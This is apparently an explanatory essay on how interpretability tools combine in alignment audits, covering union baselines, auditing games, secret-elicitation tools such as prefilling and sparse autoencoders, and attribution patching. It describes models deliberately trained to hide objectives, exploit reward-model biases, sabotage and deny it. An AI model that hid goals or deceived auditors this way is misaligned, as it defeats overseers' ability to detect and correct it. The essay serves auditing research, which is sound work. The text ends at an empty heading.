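# Complementary Coverage and Synergy Among Interpretability Tools

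## The tools, and two ways they can add up

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a language model represents internally and how it arrives at its outputs. Auditors use them alongside simpler methods, such as talking to the model, to search for hidden or unintended behaviour. Two tools can find more than either alone in two ways. In complementary coverage, the tools catch different problems, so auditors get the whole benefit by running them separately and merging the results. In synergy, one tool's output makes the other tool work better or its findings more credible, so auditors get the benefit only by using the two together.

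It is often hard to tell which of the two has happened. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model (the target) by calling tools over many steps. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool and hypothesized that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then asked the target for travel advice about Switzerland, and wrote "BINGO!" when the target recommended packing bottled water.

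A single successful run can't show that the two tools did more together than apart, though this looks like synergy because one tool supplied the guess and the other confirmed it. Anthropic also released a full transcript of an investigator agent that found the same habit without any interpretability tool. It used chat, some less usual ways of prompting, and a search over the training data, and after about 780 turns it had listed 139 odd behaviours, including promoting bottled water in travel contexts. To show synergy, one would need to know how often an agent with only chat finds the habit, and how often an agent with only the interpretability tool names it correctly. An agent with both, using no more effort than those two combined, would then have to beat their merged results.

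### What goes in and what comes out

Prompting is the simplest tool. The auditor sends text, which may include standing instructions (a system prompt) and several rounds of messages, and gets text back. In prefilling, the auditor also writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, reports that prefilling can draw out answers the target would otherwise avoid.

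Training-data search takes a keyword or description and returns matching documents from the model's training text, without touching the model itself. In the transcript that Anthropic released, the agent first blamed the target's habits on commercial bias. A search at turn 126 then returned more than 175 matches and a made-up academic study, and six turns later the agent theorized instead that training on fictional research had caused the habits.

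The other tools need the target's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to score one property, such as whether a statement is true. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) describes a method that uses probes to find which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, have different activations on true and false statements. The auditor has to choose the property beforehand, so a probe is not much help with a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

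A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this choice. It breaks an activation down into a few active features from a very large dictionary, each with a short description. The raw output is long. Sheshadri and colleagues took the top 50 features at every token position across 50 generic prompts, then had a language model discard the positions where the features shared no theme. For a target with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the remaining features included clusters such as "AI governance and oversight".

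An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question in plain English, and answers in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle received such a model's activations on a prompt and found the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may do well on such tests just by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text.

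Attribution takes a prompt and something the model produced in response, and gives each input token or internal component a score that estimates how much it contributed to that output. Many methods compute the score from gradients, which takes less compute than removing each component in turn and rerunning the model, but is less reliable.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Turner and colleagues take a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and record the activations $h^l_+$ and $h^l_-$ that each produces at layer $l$. They then add the difference to the activations $h^l$ of a new prompt, so that the layer receives

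$$h^l + c\,(h^l_+ - h^l_-)$$

where $c$ sets the strength. What comes out is text, as in ordinary prompting. With this vector added, the prompt "I hate you because" continued as a declaration of love.

Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and most forms of attribution read the model, while steering intervenes on it. An auditor can use a reading tool to show that the activations contain something about bottled water, but this doesn't show that the information affects behaviour, because models carry plenty of information that they never act on. Steering can show that pushing along a direction changes behaviour, though a hard enough push may produce behaviour that the model would never show otherwise. Some agents have both kinds of tool. The one in *automating interpretability with agents* can look up information about a feature and then steer with that feature to see what changes.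 Prompting and prefilling do neither, because they change only the text that the model receives.

### Auditing games and how they are scored

In an ordinary audit nobody knows what the auditor missed. An auditing game gets around this. One team trains a model to have a known problem, the implanted behaviour, and the auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Investigator agents can start over from the same blank state as often as anyone likes, which lets researchers measure a tool by the difference it makes to average success. (The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* won its main game 13% of the time, and 42% when an outer loop combined the findings of many parallel runs.)

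The games define success differently. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. Their agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, works until it has written 25,000 tokens and must then narrow its findings to ten predictions. They run it 16 times per target with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. A run succeeds if a separate language model judges that any of the ten predictions captures the true behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. Anthropic used a stricter rule in a blind game in January 2026. A human auditor and an automated agent faced five models, of which three were saboteurs and two were harmless, and had to predict which were the saboteurs, so wrongly accusing a harmless model counted against them.

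Implanted behaviours may also differ from the ones that models pick up by accident. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviours in the wild and asked agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change them. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. According to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers had picked the three tools because each one had helped in earlier auditing games. Findings about pairs of tools from auditing games may also fail to carry over to behaviours in the wild.

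### Four relations between two tools

Suppose there are ten target models, each with one implanted behaviour, and a limit of 100 tool calls per target. One auditor has only chat and uses 50 calls per target. Another has only training-data search and uses the other 50. Chat finds the behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation, in targets 1 to 5. Search finds those that left plain traces in the training text, in targets 4 to 8. Their merged results cover eight targets. A third auditor, with both tools and all 100 calls, finds the same eight. Having both tools helped, since each alone found only five behaviours, but this is pure complementary coverage because using them together found nothing that the separate auditors had missed.

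Now suppose ten other targets each give false information about a single obscure subject, such as beekeeping or tide tables. The auditor with chat has 50 questions and thousands of subjects to choose from, and finds the right subject for one target by luck. The second auditor has only a sparse autoencoder. For the first target, it shows beekeeping features that are oddly active on generic prompts, but the model could be lying about beekeeping, promoting it, or have read a lot about it. This auditor guesses right once, on a different target from the one the chat auditor found, so merging their reports gives two targets. An auditor with both tools sees the beekeeping features, asks the first target about beekeeping, and catches the false statements. Working this way, the auditor identifies eight of the ten targets. The six extra finds are synergy. Merging the separate reports could not have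 produced them, because they depended on using the features to choose the questions.

The two remaining relations are substitution and interference. Two tools are substitutes when they do the same job, so the second adds little to the first. An activation oracle that only reconstructs the prompt would be a substitute for reading the prompt, even if its answers looked impressive. A tool interferes when having it makes the investigator worse at something it could do without it. Sheshadri and colleagues saw their agent do worse when it could also use a steering vector meant to make the target honest. The steered replies sometimes suggested misalignment where there was none, and an agent that believes such replies follows false leads.

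| Relation (constructed numbers, out of 10 targets) | Tool A alone | Tool B alone | Separate results merged | Both tools used together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary coverage | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Synergy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Substitution | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interference | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Real pairs of tools can mix these effects. An investigator with both tools might find two targets that neither tool finds separately but miss two that they would have found with chat alone, and the total would be the same as with complementary coverage alone. Synergy can also leave the count unchanged. If steering confirms a finding that a probe only weakly supported, the auditor has better evidence for the same finding.

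### Why beating the best single tool is too low a bar

Many writers use "synergy" for something weaker. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, define human-AI synergy as

$$HAI > \max(H, AI)$$

so a combination has synergy if it outperforms whichever of the two partners does better alone. Even this proved hard to achieve. Across 370 effect sizes the combinations did worse than the better partner, by 0.23 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they beat humans working alone by 0.64.

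One of their examples shows how this definition differs from the stricter one. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy as Vaccaro and colleagues define it. But if the AI and people made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the images (0.27 × 0.19), and at least one would be right on the other 95%. The 90% could therefore come entirely from people and AI being good at classifying different birds.

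The lower bar is reasonable for decisions like these. When a person and a classifier disagree about a bird, somebody has to pick an answer and has no way to know which of them is right, so the pair won't automatically reach the 95%. Audit findings are easier to merge. If one auditor reports flattery and another reports a secret loyalty, both can go on the list, and somebody can check each against the target. Checking takes work, especially when the list has many false leads, but merging is nearly always possible and usually easy, so joint use should get credit only for what merging would have missed.

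Whether tools are complementary or synergistic affects how people should build and run audits. Different teams can run complementary tools at different times, even in organisations with different access to the model, and merge their reports at the end. The best tool to add is the one that covers what the others miss. Synergistic tools require an investigator who sees both outputs, and sees the first early enough to change what it does with the second. Giving an agent both tools may not be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often call an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, and that tools whose output clearly pointed to the hidden behaviour often failed to raise the agent's success. Synergy also makes it risky to test tools one at a time. In the beekeeping case, the sparse autoencoder finds one target in ten by itself, so anyone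 ranking tools by their solo scores would probably discard it.

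## What pooling separate tools can find

To test two tools for synergy, auditors need to know how many targets the tools find when they are used separately and their results are merged. A tool's detection set contains the targets it identifies correctly, and the union baseline is the share of all targets that are in at least one of the two detection sets.

Suppose there are 20 targets. Tool A finds 8, tool B finds 7, and 3 targets appear on both lists. Adding 8 and 7 counts those 3 twice, so the number of different targets is

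$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B| = 8 + 7 - 3 = 12$$

and the union baseline is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Compared with A alone, pooling gains 4 targets, the ones that B finds and A doesn't.

The number of targets two tools find together depends on how much their findings overlap, as well as on their separate success rates. Suppose tool A finds 8 targets and tool B finds 7. If A already finds all of B's targets, pooling gives 8 and B adds nothing. If the tools have no targets in common, pooling gives 15. A weaker tool can therefore add more than a stronger one. Suppose A and B together find 12 targets, and tool C finds only 5, all of which A misses. Pooling A with C gives 13, but anyone choosing the second tool by its success rate would pick B.

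### Tools that succeed only some of the time

Investigator agents often find a behaviour on one run and miss it on the next, so a tool has a success rate on each target and no fixed detection set. Say that on a given target, one run with tool A succeeds with probability $a$ and one run with tool B with probability $b$. Pooling fails only if both runs fail, so it succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

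This assumes that success with one tool doesn't make success with the other more likely. That is reasonable for a single target, because the two auditors share no information, but not for averages over many targets, since some targets may be hard for every tool.

If a test has two targets, and tools A and B both always find the first and never find the second, each tool has an average success rate of 50%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a prediction that pooling will find 75% of the targets, but it finds only 50%. If A instead always finds only the first target and B always finds only the second, the averages and the prediction stay the same, but pooling finds both targets.

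The formula therefore has to go target by target, with the averaging done last. For $n$ targets, with success rates $a_t$ and $b_t$ on target $t$, the union baseline is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-a_t)(1-b_t)\bigr] = 1-(1-\bar a)(1-\bar b)-\mathrm{Cov}(a_t,b_t)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. The covariance is positive when the tools do well on the same targets and negative when they do well on different ones. It is +0.25 in the first two-target case and −0.25 in the second, which accounts for the whole error.

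If the same targets are easy for both tools, the shortcut with averages overestimates what pooling their separate results would find, and a researcher who uses it may overlook real synergy. If the tools specialize in different targets, the shortcut underestimates what pooling would find, and ordinary complementary coverage looks like synergy. Avoiding both errors requires success rates for each target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set of tools 16 times per target, which is enough to estimate these rates.

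Some of the gain from pooling two tools may come simply from trying twice. If tool A has a 50% chance of finding each target, two independent runs of A find 75% of the targets on average, the same as independent runs of A and an equally good tool B. But if A always finds some targets and never finds others, running it again adds nothing, and only a different tool can help. A fair test of complementary coverage would compare the pooled pair with two runs of the better tool.

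### Pooling the false alarms

The results above count only correct findings. Outside an auditing game, auditors don't know which findings are correct, so when they merge reports they merge the mistakes too. If two tools each flag 10% of clean models and their errors are independent, together they flag $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$. The figure would be 10% if they always flagged the same clean models and 20% if they never did.

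Suppose auditors examine 100 models, 10 of which have a hidden problem. Suppose also that their tools detect problems at the rates in the 20-target example, and that each tool independently flags 10% of clean models.

| Rule for flagging a model (expected numbers, constructed) | Bad models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 90 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A flags it | 4 | 9 | 31% |
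| Either tool flags it | 6 | 17.1 | 26% |
| Both tools flag it | 1.5 | 0.9 | 63% |

Pooling finds two more bad models but adds about eight false leads. Requiring both tools to agree removes nearly all the false leads but misses most of the bad models. The middle row is better for auditors who can check a lead with little effort. Most of the added false leads don't affect the score in a game that accepts one right answer among ten predictions, such as the one run by Sheshadri and colleagues.

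When only one tool flags a model, the auditor has to decide whether to believe it. That requires knowing how often each tool flags bad models and how often it flags clean ones, and measuring the second rate requires including clean models in the test. In the example, a flag from A alone is right about 24% of the time and a flag from B alone about 20%. Knowing the rates helps the auditor decide which flag to check first, but someone still has to check it, preferably in a way that doesn't rely on either tool.

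Pooling would also work better if tools expressed less confidence when they had weaker evidence. Activation oracles don't do this reliably. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it usually answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. An auditor who pools such a tool with others can't identify its bad answers just by reading them.

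### Many tools on the same secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a range of tools separately on the same target models. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it.

- A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but refuses to say it.
- A side-constraint model receives an instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, next to an ordinary question. It follows the instruction ("deliver your message as a telegram") without disclosing it.
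- A user-gender model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman. Asked how much iron the user needs, one version recommends the dose for women and the other the dose for men. Asked directly for the user's gender, both say they can't tell.

The auditor is a smaller language model that sees one exchange with the target plus the output of one tool. It gets one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the encoded instruction. One set of tests uses ordinary exchanges, and the other uses "direct" prompts, in which the user demands the secret outright and the target usually refuses.

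The black-box tools, which use only text, include prefilling and user persona sampling. In user persona sampling, the target model writes the user's next message, which often reveals information the model would refuse to give in its own replies. The white-box tools, which use activations, include sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last, producing a list of words the model may be representing but not outputting.

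On ordinary exchanges, most of the white-box tools clearly improved the auditor's guesses. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had any secret. This mostly didn't help, and sometimes the irrelevant words made the auditor guess worse than it did with no tool. An uninformative tool can therefore do harm beyond its own false alarms if the auditor lets its output override other evidence.

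The paper's two versions differ on which method performed best on the direct prompts. Karvonen and colleagues used the later version's results as their baselines, and the white-box figures below come from those results.

| Setting | Best tools at first | Best tool after revision | Best white-box tool after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | White-box tools | User persona sampling | Logit lens, 4% |
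| Side constraint | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% | User persona sampling | Logit lens, 52% |
| User gender | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% | User persona sampling | Sparse autoencoder |

(The side-constraint figures are average scores for how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction, so 52% doesn't mean that the auditor recovered 52% of the instructions.)

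In the revised results, a single black-box tool performs best in every setting. The first results had seemed to support pooling, because white-box tools did best on secret words and black-box tools did best on the rest. The blog post that announced the work, *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, still gives that earlier ranking. Cywiński and colleagues later attributed the original Taboo result to biased training, so the apparent need for different tools came from how one family of models had learned its secret.

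It would be just as hasty to conclude from the revised results that white-box tools add nothing. A table of winners ranks averages, and an auditor who already has the winning tool wants to know whether another tool succeeds in the cases where the winner fails. The averages do give limits. Pooling can't do worse than the better tool, and it can't do better than the two rates added together:

$$\max(\bar a, \bar b) \le U \le \min(1,\ \bar a + \bar b)$$

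In the Taboo setting, the logit lens can add at most 4 percentage points to what user persona sampling finds. If user persona sampling scores above 90% in another setting, no second tool can add more than 10 points there. Within these limits, the tools' successes could overlap by any amount. Measuring the overlap requires trial-by-trial results on the same model and prompt. Other researchers could produce these results because Cywiński and colleagues released their models and code.

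There is some reason to expect the overlap to be incomplete. A model can refuse a direct demand for its secret without retrieving it, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret. One of the researchers says, in a reply to a reader under the blog post, that white-box tools succeed on a large fraction of ordinary prompts, where the model sometimes has to use the secret to answer. What a white-box tool detects therefore depends on the prompt as well as the target, so two tools could be near substitutes on one set of prompts and complementary on another.

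The 4% rate is per exchange, and an auditor can have many exchanges with the same model. If each had an independent 4% chance of revealing the word, at least one of 50 would reveal it with probability $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or 87%. But the auditor would also have dozens of wrong words and would need a way to spot the right one. And if the tool fails on a particular model for a lasting reason, more exchanges won't help.

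The user-gender setting is even less suited to pooling. As with the bird images, an auditor whose tools disagree must pick one answer. Two coin flips would have a union of 75% without giving the auditor any information about the user's gender.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried a few combinations. On their original Taboo models, prefilling and asking for the word in another language each mostly failed alone but worked very well together, so pooling their separate results would have badly underestimated the combination. They suspect that training had suppressed the English word but not its translations, in which case the effect may be specific to these models. They also describe prefilling with random noise added to the activations as highly effective on Taboo, but in their validation table the best of ten opening phrases rose only from 0% to 2.0%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. In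 the other two settings, the noise made prefilling worse.

### Later results on the same question

Karvonen and colleagues ran their activation oracle on the same three settings. It scored 21% on Taboo and 59% on side constraints, where the logit lens scored 52%, and it matched or beat the best black-box method in two of the three settings. White-box tools may therefore have more to contribute than the original comparison suggested. On Taboo, the most a white-box tool could add rises from 4 points to 21. But Karvonen and colleagues took the older tools' scores from the earlier paper without rerunning them, so they are again comparing only averages.

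Black-box tools have also done well on secrets that auditing researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which learned in training to conceal facts they know about politically sensitive topics. Prefilling, prompting with a few examples, and fine-tuning the models to be honest revealed more of these facts than the other techniques did, and the best techniques also worked on larger open-weight models.

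*Pando* (2026) addresses when the overlap should be complete. It uses models that make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. Some learn to explain the real rule, others to give a false explanation based on unrelated information, and others to give no explanation. If prompting alone elicits an adequate description of the rule, black-box access can do as well as any white-box method, and an apparent gain from interpretability may only reflect better questioning. White-box tools have more room to help when models give false explanations or none, so two tools that look redundant on models that explain themselves accurately may still be worth pooling on the others.

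The most direct evidence that overlap depends on the individual target comes from Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained Taboo models on five different words, then trained a separate activation oracle on each model's activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at reading "leaf". On models that gave hints freely and had trained only on Taboo data, these oracles recovered their own model's word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles from models with other words and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. The effect was smaller on models trained to refuse more strictly. Probes showed that the word could still be present inside the oracle that failed to report it.

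Two of these specialized oracles could have similar average scores but fail on different cases, so pooling them might recover a good deal. Here, though, the oracle trained on the original model would be the better choice. Its 94% is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues report for the same game. The studies differ in several ways, including the base model, the prompts, and the training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Taboo models on data that was 90% ordinary chat, to keep the secret from being unnaturally easy to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that how researchers train such test models strongly affects how interpretable they are. A union baseline measured on one set of models may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same tools and the same kind of secret.

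## One tool choosing where another looks

Pooling assumes that auditors can run each tool on everything of interest. Some tools are too expensive for that, because they test one component, prompt or document at a time, and a large model can have billions of components to test. Auditors can instead use a cheap tool to decide where to apply the expensive one. The value of such a handoff is the second tool's performance on inputs that the first tool chose, minus its performance on inputs that a default or random rule chose, at equal cost:

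$$V = P_B(\text{inputs chosen by tool A}) - P_B(\text{inputs chosen by the default rule})$$

Equal cost means that an auditor who follows the default rule can spend on extra checks whatever tool A would have cost.

Suppose 20 of a model's 10,000 components matter for some behaviour, and an auditor can afford 500 checks with a tool that is always right. Checking at random finds one of the 20 on average. Now suppose that a cheaper tool can rank all the components for the price of 100 checks, and that 15 of the 20 are among its top 400. The auditor who uses the ranking finds 15, so the handoff is worth 14 components. More generally, if $k$ of $N$ components matter, the budget is $m$ checks, and the auditor gets far enough down the ranking to reach a share $r$ of the important ones, then

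$$V = k\left(r - \frac{m}{N}\right)$$

As $m$ approaches $N$ the value disappears, since an auditor who can check everything has no need of a ranking.

Random choice is easy to beat, and few auditors choose at random. They know that some layers are usually more useful than others, or they search documents for words the model keeps repeating. A first tool can do far better than random choice and still add nothing to these habits, so the fairest comparison is with the best rule an auditor could follow without the tool.

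### A cheap ranking and an exact check

To find out which components of a model produce a given answer, researchers use activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts as an example. One gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country, and the other gives the city as Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing run. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, that component helped to produce it. The effect of component $n$ is

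$$I(n) = L(\text{Barcelona run with } n \text{ replaced}) - L(\text{Barcelona run})$$

where $L$ is the negative log probability of "Spain", which goes up as the model gets worse at predicting it.

Testing each component requires a separate forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, because they count each neuron separately at each token.

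Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient, which is how fast $L$ would change if each activation changed very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the actual difference between the two runs gives the estimate:

$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{Beijing}} - n_{\text{Barcelona}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

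This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many components there are. The researcher then sorts the components by the size of the estimate and works down the list, testing each with activation patching, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so ranking the 2.7 billion neurons takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, and checking the top 1,000 brings the total to 1,004. The same compute would be enough to test about one in 2.7 million neurons chosen at random. If 100 neurons mattered, the chance of that random sample including any of them would be about 1 in 27,000.

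This handoff counts as synergy. Used separately with the same total compute, attribution patching would give an unchecked ranking, and activation patching would give exact effects for about a thousand neurons that almost certainly don't matter. Combining those results wouldn't give exact effects for the neurons that do matter. But the synergy exists only because compute is limited. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity that activation patching measures exactly, so anyone with enough compute for 2.7 billion runs wouldn't need the estimates. Kramár and colleagues note that their work brings no benefit for large components and short prompts, where researchers already have enough compute to patch everything.

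Checking the top of the list exposes components that the ranking overrated. Underrating a component is a more serious error, because nobody checks the components low on the list. One cause is saturation. When an attention weight, which sets how much a head draws on a given token, is near its maximum, a slight change to its inputs barely affects it, so the gradient is near zero even though replacing the whole activation might change the weight a lot. Cancellation can also make estimates too low. If a component pushes the answer up by one route and down by another, a small error in estimating one route can make the total effect look like zero.

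Kramár and colleagues reduce the first error by computing the attention step exactly. For the second, they repeat the estimate several times, each time switching off the gradient through a different layer. They also patch random groups of the components that the ranking left out. This is a poor way to find important components, but it puts an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, they counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components, including the compute used for the ranking. Attribution patching beat every alternative, and their corrected version did even better.

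Attribution patching is still a standard first step in 2026, and recent research is mostly about its errors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two replacements for the plain gradient. One averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and the other uses a different backward signal, which conserves attribution from layer to layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change, and propose a score for how far to trust each estimate:

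$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. When $\tilde R$ is near zero, the estimate is probably sound, and when it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The researcher then corrects only the estimates with high $\tilde R$ by adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$.

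In one example, GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". An attention head that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. Its $\tilde R$ is 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moves it to 12th.

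Deciding which estimates to correct is also a handoff, and Zhang and Wang measured how much it helps. On the same task, correcting only the heads with high scores gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation, and correcting heads chosen at random did much worse. The score is less precise on Pythia-410M, a smaller model than most in the study, where the 0.3 threshold catches 89% of the estimates that are off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flags are that far off. Even a five-step version of the correction only reduced the average error on the five most important components from 53% to 49% for prompts about facts in Llama 3.1 8B.

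In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also use exact patching to improve the estimates. They patch a few components exactly, measure the errors in their estimates, and use those errors to correct the estimates for components they never patched. This can work because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

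### From features to training documents

In attribution patching, both tools examine the same components. A tool that examines a model's activations can also direct another tool to something outside the model, as happened in an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team trained a version of Claude to put high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, ahead of what people want. The training text described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

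chrisg777, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a set of reading notes on the research, gives the training steps. After reading the documents, the model practised exploiting 47 of the biases, and further training punished it for admitting this. It went on to exploit the five biases that it had only read about, as well as new ones that the researchers described to it in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, of which the chocolate was one result.

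Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts through an API. The first three found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. According to chrisg777, only two of the successful teams could use sparse autoencoders.

A United Nations University summary credits sparse autoencoders with linking the model's odd behaviour to the training data about reward-model biases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show how such a link can work. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and measured how active each sparse autoencoder feature was at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that was also active wherever the model exploited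 a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases. An auditor could therefore start from an out-of-place film recommendation, identify the feature, look up the training text that activates it most, and find documents that explain the recommendation.

It is less clear whether a team would have followed this path. In the original Llama model, the feature is mostly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its description wouldn't suggest reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also knew the answer when they examined the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team in a real game.

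The third successful team in the original game had no sparse autoencoder, but its auditors could search the training data directly, as the investigator agent did in Anthropic's transcript from the automated version of the game. Both teams that could use features also found the objective, so the handoff made no visible difference to whether a team with data access succeeded. Three teams are far too few to show whether it helps, and the features may have saved time or made a team more confident. The fourth team's failure doesn't show whether features matter, because that team lacked the weights and the data as well.

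Ordinary search was a good default here because the documents describe the behaviours in plain words. Someone who has noticed the chocolate can search for "chocolate" and "recipes". Features should be more useful when a behaviour shares no words with the training text behind it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case closer to this, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. A tool that puts activations into words suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

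Searching for words from the prompt probably wouldn't have found these examples, because the problem was that the prompts and replies were in different languages. But a simple filter for that mismatch would have caught them, and a Russian answer to an English question is a good reason to try one. The value of the handoff depends on how likely the researchers were to think of that filter.

### Choosing which features to steer with

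A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of features for steering a model, and researchers usually choose among them by reading the texts that activate each one. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead chose features by their effect on the model's output, and compared this method with random choice.

Their test starts by applying the logit lens to the feature itself, which gives 20 tokens that the feature should make more likely. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next token, and compute

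$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

The output score is this number minus its value without the amplification. The test needs only one forward pass per feature, so it takes much less compute than generating and judging whole texts at several steering strengths.

One feature in the study is active on the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. Steering hard with it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Early layers tend to have features of the first kind, which reflect what the model has read, and late layers tend to have features of the second kind, which affect what it writes.

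With no filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's 20 tokens. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Using only late layers gives about 0.8 without any scoring, so filtering by output score adds 0.3 to 0.6 tokens over that simpler rule.

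These counts overstate how well the method works, because the same 20 tokens determine both the score and the result. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent check. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

| AxBench score for Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
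| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench first reported. Part of that gain appeared in their rerun before they filtered any features, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Their unfiltered rerun is the better baseline, since removing features at random would leave its average about the same. Against that baseline, filtering adds 0.25 points at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 31. The gain is real, but steering still scores far below asking the model for the concept.

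AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so the filter removes a concept along with its feature. The improved average shows that the test predicts which features will steer well, but not that an auditor will find a good feature for the concept they need to steer toward. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) comes closer to that problem. It reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Adding these neighbours could therefore improve the choice.

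### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

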